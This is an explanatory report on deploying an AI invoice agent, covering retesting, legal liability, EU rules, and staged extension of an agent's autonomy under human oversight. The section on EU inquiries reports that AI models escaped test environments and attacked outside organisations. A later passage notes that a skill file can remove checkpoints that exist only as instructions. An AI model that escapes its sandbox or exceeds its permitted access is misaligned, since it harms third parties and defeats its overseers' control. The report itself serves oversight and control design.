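The result is valid only for the deployment that the department tested. Pan, Hong and Xie call for retesting the affected parts after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow. A change that improves the average can still cause new errors. When Li and colleagues' extra training raised Qwen3.8-27B's average by nine points, its observed success rate rose on 291 of the 507 tasks but fell on 126. Many of the small changes were probably due to chance, but a department that looked only at the average would miss the real losses.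 When the model version changes, the department should run the old and new agents on the same invoices and look at each one that only the old agent got right.

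## Legal responsibility and legal limits on delegation

An agent that passes its acceptance test will still make some mistakes, and the company that uses it (the deployer) can't shift liability for them to the software. American law is fairly clear that an agent's contracts bind the deployer, but much less clear about who pays when the agent harms someone. Some laws also require a person to make certain decisions, however well the agent performs.

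### How an agent's email binds a company

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under their control. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be sued for breaking the agreement. Software cannot agree to anything or pay damages, so American law treats it as its user's instrument. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took the same approach to a shopping agent, calling it "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

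The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, calls such software an "electronic agent". Under section 14 of the Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (2000), two companies' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew about it. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted UETA. E-SIGN, a federal statute, also applies in New York. It prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound. E-SIGN therefore leaves attribution to other law, such as section 9 of UETA, which attributes a record to a person if it was that person's act, including an act through an electronic agent.

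If the invoice agent emails a supplier "we accept the revised price", the supplier can probably hold the company to that price. American sales law lets the parties change a price even if neither gives anything in return.

The answer is less certain if the department had told the agent never to discuss prices. When an employee exceeds her authority, the company has to honour the deal only if the other side reasonably believed she had that authority ("apparent authority"). UETA was written with simpler programs in mind, such as one that reorders goods when stock runs low and accepts only terms its owner has set, whereas a language model can accept a price that nobody told it to accept. Courts could apply the rule about employees by analogy, or treat everything the agent sends as the company's own act. The Ninth Circuit observed that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on responsibility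 for AI agents. A notice in every email saying that only the purchasing manager can agree to price changes would help the company under the first approach, and might help under the second.

### Contracts made by mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's agent if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. For example, a customer's employee might type 1,000 instead of 100 in an order to a sales agent. To undo the order, the individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The parties can't remove this right by contract. A deployer can avoid most such cases by having its agent repeat the order and ask for confirmation.

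This protection does not cover the agent's own mistakes, which fall under the ordinary law of mistake, summarised in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. The company can avoid the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the contract, seriously affected the bargain, and was not a risk the company bore. It must also show either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. If the invoice agent accepted a price of $40,000 for fittings that normally cost $4,000, the company would have a good case, because the supplier should have noticed. At $4,400 it would have almost none. The supplier could also argue that the company bore the risk, because a party that knowingly acts on limited information usually does. That argument might apply to every company that lets a fallible model agree to prices.

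In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered a related problem. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. Because programs had made the contracts without human involvement, the majority considered what the seller's programmer had known from writing the program until the trades took place. It found that he had not set out to exploit a mistake and ruled against the exchange. This test works for a program with fixed rules but is harder to apply to a language model, because the people who build it, configure it and give it the task know different things, and none of them chooses the price.

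### When the agent harms someone

Contracts don't cover all the damage an agent can do. It might email one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, or give a customer false information. A person who sues for negligence has to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. Courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence, but they commonly make an exception when a business gives its customer false information.

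The best-known example of a company being held responsible for its chatbot's statements is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. The page it linked to said that the discount was not available after travel. Moffatt paid about C$1,630 for two flights, and Air Canada refused to refund the discount. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest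 and fees.

The case has limited weight as a precedent because it comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, whose decisions don't bind other courts, and concerns a chatbot that only gave information. Air Canada also relied on contract terms that it failed to produce, so a company that produced such terms might have limited its liability. Moffatt had to prove little. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, without any evidence of how the airline had built or tested the chatbot. If other courts follow this approach, liability for negligence will be nearly automatic when a company's chatbot makes false statements to customers.

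California has dealt with Air Canada's argument by statute. Since January 2026, AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The injured person must still prove the claim, and the defendant may still raise other defences, such as disputing causation, arguing that nobody could have foreseen the harm, or blaming another party. A company that can show a workflow contract, test results and the harness's logs is therefore in a much better position than one that can only say the agent acted unexpectedly.

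### Defective software in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and each member state must write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume it when it is likely. A manufacturer cannot exclude this liability in its terms of use.

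Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death or injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used professionally. A company therefore can't use it to recover money lost because its agent misread an invoice, though a person whose home assistant destroys the family photographs may have a claim against the manufacturer. A company that uses an agent isn't normally a manufacturer under the directive, but it can become one by substantially modifying the product.

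### A forged invoice within the limit

The invoice agent may pay up to $5,000 without asking. Suppose a supplier has delivered fittings worth $4,000, and a fraudster sends an invoice in the supplier's name that lists a different bank account. The department does not yet require bank details to come from the supplier register, so the agent matches the invoice to the order and pays. Two weeks later, the supplier asks for its money.

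The department still owes the supplier $4,000, because paying a stranger doesn't settle the debt. It may have a defence if the supplier's own carelessness made the fraud possible, for example by letting a criminal take over its email account. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a car dealer sent about $736,000 for twenty vehicles to a fraudster who had hacked the seller's email. A federal appeals court sent the case back for trial to establish whether either side had failed to take ordinary care and contributed to the loss. On that approach, a court would ask why the department let its agent accept a new account number without confirming it by telephone, and it would probably ask the same if a clerk had made the payment.

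The bank is unlikely to refund the money. Rules on unauthorised payments protect customers whose credentials someone has misused, but the department gave the agent its credentials and the agent stayed within its limit. For business transfers in the United States, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code also lets a bank rely on the account number alone, even if the name belongs to someone else, unless the bank knows about the mismatch. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number and warn the payer of a mismatch before a transfer. A bank that fails to check may have to refund the payment. But companies can opt out of the check when they submit payments in batches, and an accounts department that did so to save time would not receive the warning. The harness should treat a mismatch warning as a refusal and send the invoice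 to a person.

Consumer protections against unauthorised payments don't clearly cover an agent's bad judgement. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent that is given a $5,000 holiday budget and books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the spending and the airline delivered what the agent ordered, so the loss involves neither fraud nor non-delivery. A signed mandate would prove only what the user had authorised. Wagman finds no rule that decides whether the user, the AI provider, the merchant, the platform or the payment company is responsible.

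The department could try to recover the money from the software vendor. Business software contracts commonly disclaim the accuracy of AI output, make the customer responsible for reviewing it, and cap the vendor's liability at the past twelve months' fees. At 40 cents per run and 4,000 invoices a month, those fees come to $19,200, so the cap would cover this loss. But the department would first have to show that the vendor broke the contract, and it is weak evidence of a breach that the agent followed its instructions and accepted a good forgery. If a fault in the agent let through forty such invoices, the loss would be $160,000, and the department would bear most of it because of the cap.

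Whether insurance covers a loss depends on the policy's wording. General liability insurance covers injury and damage to others, so it wouldn't replace the department's own stolen money. Cover for claims by others may be shrinking, because Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The relevant policy for a forged invoice is crime insurance, and courts have disagreed about what it covers even when no AI was involved. In 2016 a federal appeals court denied Apache, an oil company, cover under a computer fraud clause after its staff changed a supplier's bank details because of a forged letter. In 2018 another appeals court granted cover to American Tooling Center, which had lost about $834,000 in a similar fraud.

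Many insurers now sell separate cover for payments made through deception, often with a low limit and a condition that someone confirms new bank details by telephone. The policy may refer to a deceived employee, and it is unsettled whether such wording applies when the fraudster deceived only software. The department should therefore get the insurer's answer in writing before it switches the agent on.

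| Party | Likely result for the department | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Still has to pay the $4,000 | Whether the supplier shares the loss if criminals used its email account |
| Bank | No refund | Whether an agent's error can ever make a payment "unauthorised" |
| Software vendor | Little or nothing | What counts as a defect when a forgery deceives an agent |
| Insurer | Depends on the policy | Whether deceiving an agent counts as deceiving an employee |

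The department will therefore probably bear the loss, unless its insurer pays or the receiving bank can freeze the money in time. A lawsuit over any of the open questions would cost far more than $4,000, which is one reason courts may take years to settle them. The department would benefit more from rules against taking bank details from an invoice than from a claim against the vendor.

### Strict liability or fault

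The harder policy question is when a deployer should pay for harm its agent causes to people who never chose to deal with the agent. Strict liability would make the deployer pay for any such harm, while a fault-based rule would make it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. Current law mixes the two. Deployers generally have to honour their agents' contracts regardless of fault, but most negligence claims depend on fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have kept the fault-based rule and made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

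The best argument for strict liability is that a fault-based rule lets companies delegate too much. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that under a fault-based rule, a careful company will ignore the harm that remains after it has taken reasonable precautions, because somebody else pays for it. In the earlier cost example, suppose the agent gets 0.5% of invoices wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each missed error costs an outsider $5,000. For each invoice, the check costs $1.50 and prevents $20 of expected harm, so a reasonable company runs the check.

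| | Agent with checks | Clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company per invoice | $1.92 | $6.00 |
| Remaining expected harm to outsiders | $5.00 | $0 |
| Total | $6.92 | $6.00 |

Under a fault-based rule, the company uses the agent and saves $4.08, although the clerk is cheaper when everyone's costs are counted. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the $5.00, so it would keep the clerk. A court could in principle find the decision to delegate careless, but courts usually examine how a company carried out an activity and rarely whether it should have done less of it. Under strict liability, the injured person also doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside a model that even its developer can't fully explain.

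The best argument against strict liability is that it could discourage companies from using a safer agent. An employer normally has to pay for an employee's mistake only if the employee was careless. Suppose that clerks cause ten harmful errors a month, four of them through carelessness, and that an agent causes five, none of which a careful clerk would have avoided. The company would pay for four errors if it used clerks and, under strict liability, for all five if it used the agent, even though the agent causes half as many harmful errors. Strict liability can also make a small company pay for harm it couldn't have prevented, because the company can't inspect or retrain the model it rents.

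A third option is to judge the agent's action as if an employee had taken it. The deployer would be liable whenever a careful clerk would have acted differently, and the injured person would not have to examine how the model works. In the last example, the company would have good reason to use the agent and would pay for none of its errors. Outsiders would still bear the cost of excusable errors, so the option doesn't fully answer Shavell's objection. For office work it seems the most practical of the three, because courts know what to expect of a careful clerk. It is less useful for tasks that no person has ever done, such as negotiating with a thousand suppliers at once.

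Wagman suggests assigning losses in advance, for example to the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For the forged invoice, that party is the accounts department, which could have required bank details to come from the register. For a holiday agent that misreads a clear instruction, it is probably the provider. The card industry similarly assigned some losses in advance when it made whichever party had not adopted chip technology responsible for certain counterfeit fraud. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing payment standards will agree on such a scheme, because each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else.

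### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the person must still be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

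Article 22 protects natural persons, so an agent can reject a large company's invoice without infringing it. But some suppliers are freelancers. If the agent holds a translator's invoice for two days because the order number is missing, the effect is probably too small to count. Article 22 may well apply if the agent decides she is a fraudster and bars her from further work, so the department should have a person make that decision.

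Having a clerk click "approve" may not be enough to stop a decision from counting as solely automated. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The human reviewer therefore needs the authority, information and time to reach a different result. People often approve requests they should refuse, so a decision can be solely automated in practice even if a company has assigned someone to review it.

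Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed rewriting it so that it is no longer framed as a right not to be subject to such decisions, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the change, found in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early draft from the member states had dropped the change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that negotiations with the European Parliament come next. The existing article applies until they adopt a new text.

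### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on access to education. Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. It also wants the people in charge to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the system. Article 26 covers deployers, who must:

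- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system and report serious incidents
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months
- inform workers before using it at their workplace

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged, so companies already know what they will have to do.

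An agent that matches and pays invoices is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the department gave it another task. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate people in work-related relationships or help decide whether to end those relationships, so it could cover an agent that ranks freelancers by the quality of their work and suggests whom to drop. The department should therefore check the classification when it buys the software and whenever it extends the agent's scope.

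Some duties also apply to ordinary agents. The amended Article 4, also on EUR-Lex, requires deployers to take measures to help their staff understand AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Since August 2026, providers have also had to design their systems so that people who interact with them directly are told they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. For the invoice agent, a disclosure line at the end of each email would be enough.

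### Work that needs a licence or a signature

Professional rules mostly let an agent prepare work but require a qualified person to take responsibility for it. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief with court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. They were allowed to use the tool, but they were responsible for what they submitted.

Other laws require a person to make certain decisions. In California, since 2025, only a physician or another qualified health professional may deny insurance coverage for a treatment on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. An Illinois law passed in August 2025 prohibits AI systems from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy, though therapists may use them for administrative work such as scheduling.

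In accounting, the invoice agent can post entries and prepare reports, but a qualified auditor has to sign the audit opinion. At companies listed in the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the financial reports. They can't defend a false certification by saying an agent prepared the figures, so they have a personal reason to ask how the department controls the agent.

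### Websites that refuse agents

An agent may also need the consent of whoever runs the website it visits. The leading dispute concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet's built-in assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its agents out. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so. Amazon sued under federal and California computer hacking laws.

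In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that the judge relied on an earlier case that Facebook won against a company that kept using Facebook users' accounts after a formal warning. On that view, a company that has a customer's permission to use an account still needs the website's permission.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August. Comet runs on the customer's computer and sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the customer accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity probably doesn't access them. It added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects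 Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent. The case is now back in the district court and has not been decided.

The ruling covers only one product and two statutes, so it does not establish a general right to send agents to any website. It leaves open whether Perplexity would be liable for the assistant's actions under other laws. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) ties the result to agents that run on the shopper's own machine. An agent that logs in from its provider's servers would contact the website directly, so the court's reasoning might not protect that provider.

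This matters if the invoice agent downloads invoices from suppliers' websites. If the user is the one who accesses a website, the accounts department breaks any terms that prohibit automated access. The supplier could then close the account or sue for breach of contract. The department should read the terms before it gives the agent a login, and ask for written permission where they are unclear. The agent should identify itself and stop if the website blocks it.

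### The EU's inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The AI Act also regulates the companies that develop the most powerful models, and two accidents may show how far those rules extend. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

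On 14 October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) revealed the EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had supplied documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations would be the next step and could open in December or slip to January. None had been announced as of 6 December. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

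The companies may not have broken any rule that applies to them. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore consider the tests outside the AI Office's authority. Bloomberg's sources disagree and say the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The Act's text gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach real companies' systems. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and neither developer intended its model to leave the test environment. If a model was already on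 the market at the time of the test, the exemption would be much harder to invoke. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

Even a large fine would not compensate the organisations that the agents attacked, because the money would go to public budgets. Those organisations would have to bring their own claims under national law, and would face the same questions about fault and proof as anyone else harmed by an agent.

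## Trust: how much work agents are given and how scope is extended

The law determines who pays for an agent's mistakes, but the delegator decides how much work to give it. After three months without a complaint, the accounts department may want to let its invoice agent release payments without approval. Whether that is sensible depends on what the agent was tested on during those months.

Trust is warranted when a delegator's reliance on an agent for a given step matches the evidence about that step. Tomašev and colleagues call this match "trust calibration". A clerk who approves an agent's payment requests quickly may have warranted trust or may be acting from habit, and the two can look the same until the evidence changes. After a model update, a clerk with warranted trust starts reading the requests again, while one acting from habit keeps approving them quickly.

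Because agents' abilities are uneven across tasks (the "jagged frontier"), success at one step is weak evidence, or none, of success at the next. Suppose the agent has matched 3,000 invoices without an error while a clerk made the payments. The agent has never had to decide whether a new bank account is genuine, so its record contains no evidence that it can. A wrong match often fails the next check, but a payment to a fraudster may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains. The department therefore needs separate evidence for payments, and it should wait for suppliers' monthly statements before counting a payment as correct.

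### Signs of habit

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They rated how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and documentation. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in the ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. If trust followed evidence about each kind of work, the activity would probably matter more. However, the remaining 70.3% may include sensible adjustments that cancel out in the averages, for example if one developer trusts an agent more with tests and another trusts it more with documentation.

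The answers about approving actions are harder to reconcile with warranted trust. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 67% of the others, a difference that may be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to often approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions without close review.

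Quick approval can be reasonable if the agent works in a sandbox. But developers who gave agents more autonomy did not use more safeguards, and only 20% of all respondents logged or audited agents' actions. Most therefore lacked the records needed to judge whether their trust was warranted. The survey relied on volunteers' self-reports, so the exact percentages deserve less weight than the overall pattern.

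A permission setting that a user chooses for one task can also apply to every later task. Anthropic found in June 2026 that almost half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule for system commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly everything. A user may write such a rule just to stop prompts about one harmless script.

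### How much work companies delegate

Pan and colleagues give the most detailed account of agents across different industries. Between April and November 2025, they did 20 case studies and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom described systems in regular use or on trial. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person stepped in, and 47% for fewer than five. 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the agent's work. In the case studies, 15 of the 20 teams used no formal benchmark, and 16 had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and decides only how to carry out each task.

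These shares are rough. Only 60 people answered the question about steps and 31 the one about evaluation, so the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points even in a random sample. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited through their own networks and events about AI agents. The data are also more than a year old, and newer models can work for much longer.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) found similar restraint among 12 companies. Seven used AI assistants for work such as writing and explaining code, four gave agents bounded tasks such as analysing faults, and one used several agents in a pipeline. All had access to capable agents, but they differed mainly in whether they could limit an agent's information and output well enough for regular use.

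Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions to see how much freedom people give agents. In Claude Code, its coding agent, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. A turn runs from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users who had run 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic infers that experienced users watch for trouble instead of checking every action. That is plausible, but people who trust agents also tend to use them more, so some heavy users may have been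 less cautious from the start.

Anthropic also examined nearly a million tool calls by agents that its customers had built. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept staff from inspecting the data by hand. The 0.8% figure can also understate the risk because it counts calls instead of tasks. If an invoice run makes 50 calls and ends with one payment, only 2% of its calls are irreversible even though every run moves money.

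### Measurements since February

Two later sources also measured turn length. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. *AI Agent Autonomy* (jellyfishresearch) used data from companies that connect their coding tools to Jellyfish, a software analytics firm.

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
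|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| jellyfishresearch | Spring 2026 | 1 minute (the shortest time its method can record) | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | February to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

The three groups of users differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of delegation. One agent in the Jellyfish data ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish.

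Baumann and colleagues found that agents wrote over 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions. The share of such sessions rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in the most recent months. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or objected to its work in half of turns. Developers who publish their sessions are early adopters, so other users may delegate less.

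People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions up to April. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a later figure from Anthropic's own AI research and development, where Claude "leads" 26% of the work but is not fully autonomous in any measured part. The paper warns that such totals can hide a line of research in which AI leads every task, so it calls for separate figures for each type of task.

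Approval rates have been harder to interpret since 14 August 2026, when Anthropic made its automatic reviewer the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In late October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Before August, users had to choose automatic approval, and that choice gave some indication of trust, but now many get it by default. Interruptions are a better sign of whether people are still paying attention. Baumann and colleagues found that the interruption rate stayed stable over a period that includes the first weeks after the change.

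### Unused capacity or justified caution

Anthropic describes the gap between what agents can do and what people let them do as a "deployment overhang". It compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete nearly five-hour tasks with a 50% success rate. It also reports that Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

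The comparison with METR is weak. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, since METR counts the time a person would need. A 50% success rate is also too low for most delegated work. The staff figures are better evidence because the agent's freedom and success rate both rose, but better models could explain both changes.

Pan and colleagues interpret the restraint they found as a deliberate choice by teams to give up some capability for control, because reliability was their biggest problem. Baumann and colleagues argue that agents' autonomy is growing faster than oversight. In their data, code written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 apparent security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for code that people wrote themselves. The difference doesn't prove that delegation caused the extra flaws, because an automatic scanner counted them and people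 may use agents for different kinds of projects.

An experiment could decide between these views by giving the agent the next step that people still do themselves. The accounts department could let the agent release a random half of the small payments that a clerk now releases, then compare the full cost of the two groups after a few months, including errors that suppliers report late. The caution would have been justified if the agent's extra losses exceeded the value of the clerk's time, but would have wasted money if the agent's group cost less because the clerk had been correcting almost nothing.

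The right amount of autonomy probably differs from step to step. Anthropic notes that people can test software fairly easily, while checking work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. A company may also stay cautious out of habit, for example by keeping a limit it set for a 2025 model without testing a newer one. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. Better controls could therefore lead to more delegation even without a better model.

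### Widening scope one step at a time

Researchers have long described automation as a continuum. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) explains that a system may suggest an action, act unless a person vetoes it, or act and then inform the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compiles several scales of autonomy for AI agents, including one based on the user's role.

A single level of autonomy rarely suits a whole job. According to *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents that adapt their autonomy, programmers may want strict oversight for some files or actions and much lighter oversight for others. They often discover their preferences only after working with an agent for a while. The accounts department should therefore assign a stage to each step. For payments, the stages could look like this.

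| Stage | What the agent does | Evidence required to enter the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Records what it would pay, while a clerk works independently | It has passed the tests on past invoices |
| Propose | Drafts payments that a clerk checks and enters | One month of live invoices without a wrong decision |
| Act with approval | Sends each payment after a clerk approves it | 300 drafts in a row that needed no correction |
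| Act within limits | Pays small invoices to unchanged accounts alone | Enough correct payments for the limit; the clerk has caught planted errors; the payment system has blocked every forbidden test payment |

The planted errors matter because a clerk's approvals are evidence only if the clerk read the work. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed also limited exposure at first, either by releasing agents to their own employees or by giving the agents read-only access. Two teams sent uncertain results to experts and checked a random sample of the confident ones, so they kept collecting evidence after release.

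The number of correct payments needed for the last stage depends on the money at risk. As in the acceptance test, n payments without an error rule out only error rates above about 3/n. Suppose the agent will make N payments a month of up to L dollars each, and the department can accept an expected loss of B dollars a month. If a wrong payment loses the full amount, the department needs

n ≥ 3 · N · L / B

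With 1,000 payments a month of up to $500 and an acceptable loss of $1,000, the department needs 1,500 correct payments, or about six weeks of work. For 200 payments a month of up to $5,000, it needs 3,000, which would take 15 months. Large payments are rarer and each can do more damage, so the department needs more evidence and gathers it more slowly. It will probably change the model before the 15 months are over and have to restart the count. It should therefore expect to keep human approval for large payments, even if the agent never makes a mistake.

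A person should decide when to widen the agent's scope, but software should be able to narrow it at once. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers" that cancel an agent's access when its record suddenly worsens or its behaviour looks suspicious. The department could use these triggers:

- a wrong payment returns that type of payment to approval
- a new model, prompt or tool returns the affected steps to observation
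- a sharp rise in exceptions or blocked calls pauses new work
- a clerk's failure to catch planted errors suspends any further widening

Stepping back after a wrong payment limits the damage while somebody looks for the cause, even though one error after 3,000 correct payments doesn't prove that the agent is unreliable. The second trigger applies even when the new model is better. Pan and colleagues found that upgrades can break working agents, and some teams kept the old model running alongside the new one.

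As with other limits, the harness or the payment system has to enforce the current stage. A further reason, from *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, is that a skill (a reusable file of instructions for an agent) can remove a checkpoint that exists only as an instruction.

### Relying on other people's evidence

A company buying its first agent has no record of its own of the agent's work, so it may look at the agent's reputation. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as a public, verifiable history of reliability, and trust as the private threshold a delegator sets for a particular task. An agent with a good reputation may still fall below the threshold for a high-stakes task. It can also improve its reputation score by accepting only easy work. An agent that has processed a million routine invoices may never have handled a forged one. The paper therefore proposes replacing the single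 score with signed credentials, each for a specific skill. Credentials would fit the step-by-step approach better, but a buyer would still have to know whether the issuer is honest and competent.

Certification means that an independent body has tested the agent against a standard. Like the department's own acceptance test, a certificate covers only one deployment, so a certificate for read-only access is little help in deciding whether to trust the agent with payments. An auditor can examine the department's actual deployment by sampling the logs, comparing payments with bank statements and trying to break the limits, but will miss any problem that neither the records nor the tests reveal.

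Insurance compensates for a loss but doesn't make the agent more reliable. A low premium is some evidence of reliability if the insurer has examined the agent, because the insurer's own money is at stake. A policy that excludes AI errors gives no such evidence. The department can use all these sources to choose a product and perhaps to shorten the observation stage, but it still needs that stage because outside evidence doesn't show how the agent will perform with the department's own suppliers, records and staff.

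### Keeping the skill to step in

Passing difficult cases to people is safe only if they can handle them. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 coding sessions, users rated as experts in the task reached a verified success in 15% of the sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Claude judged both the users' expertise and the outcomes from the same transcripts, so the connection between the two may look stronger than it is.

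Delegation can erode this expertise, because the routine work that an agent takes over also prepares people for difficult cases. People interviewed for *Agentic AI in Industry* feared losing track of their own code because agents produced it faster than anyone could review it. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. This could happen if a developer trained a model on approvals people had given without thinking.

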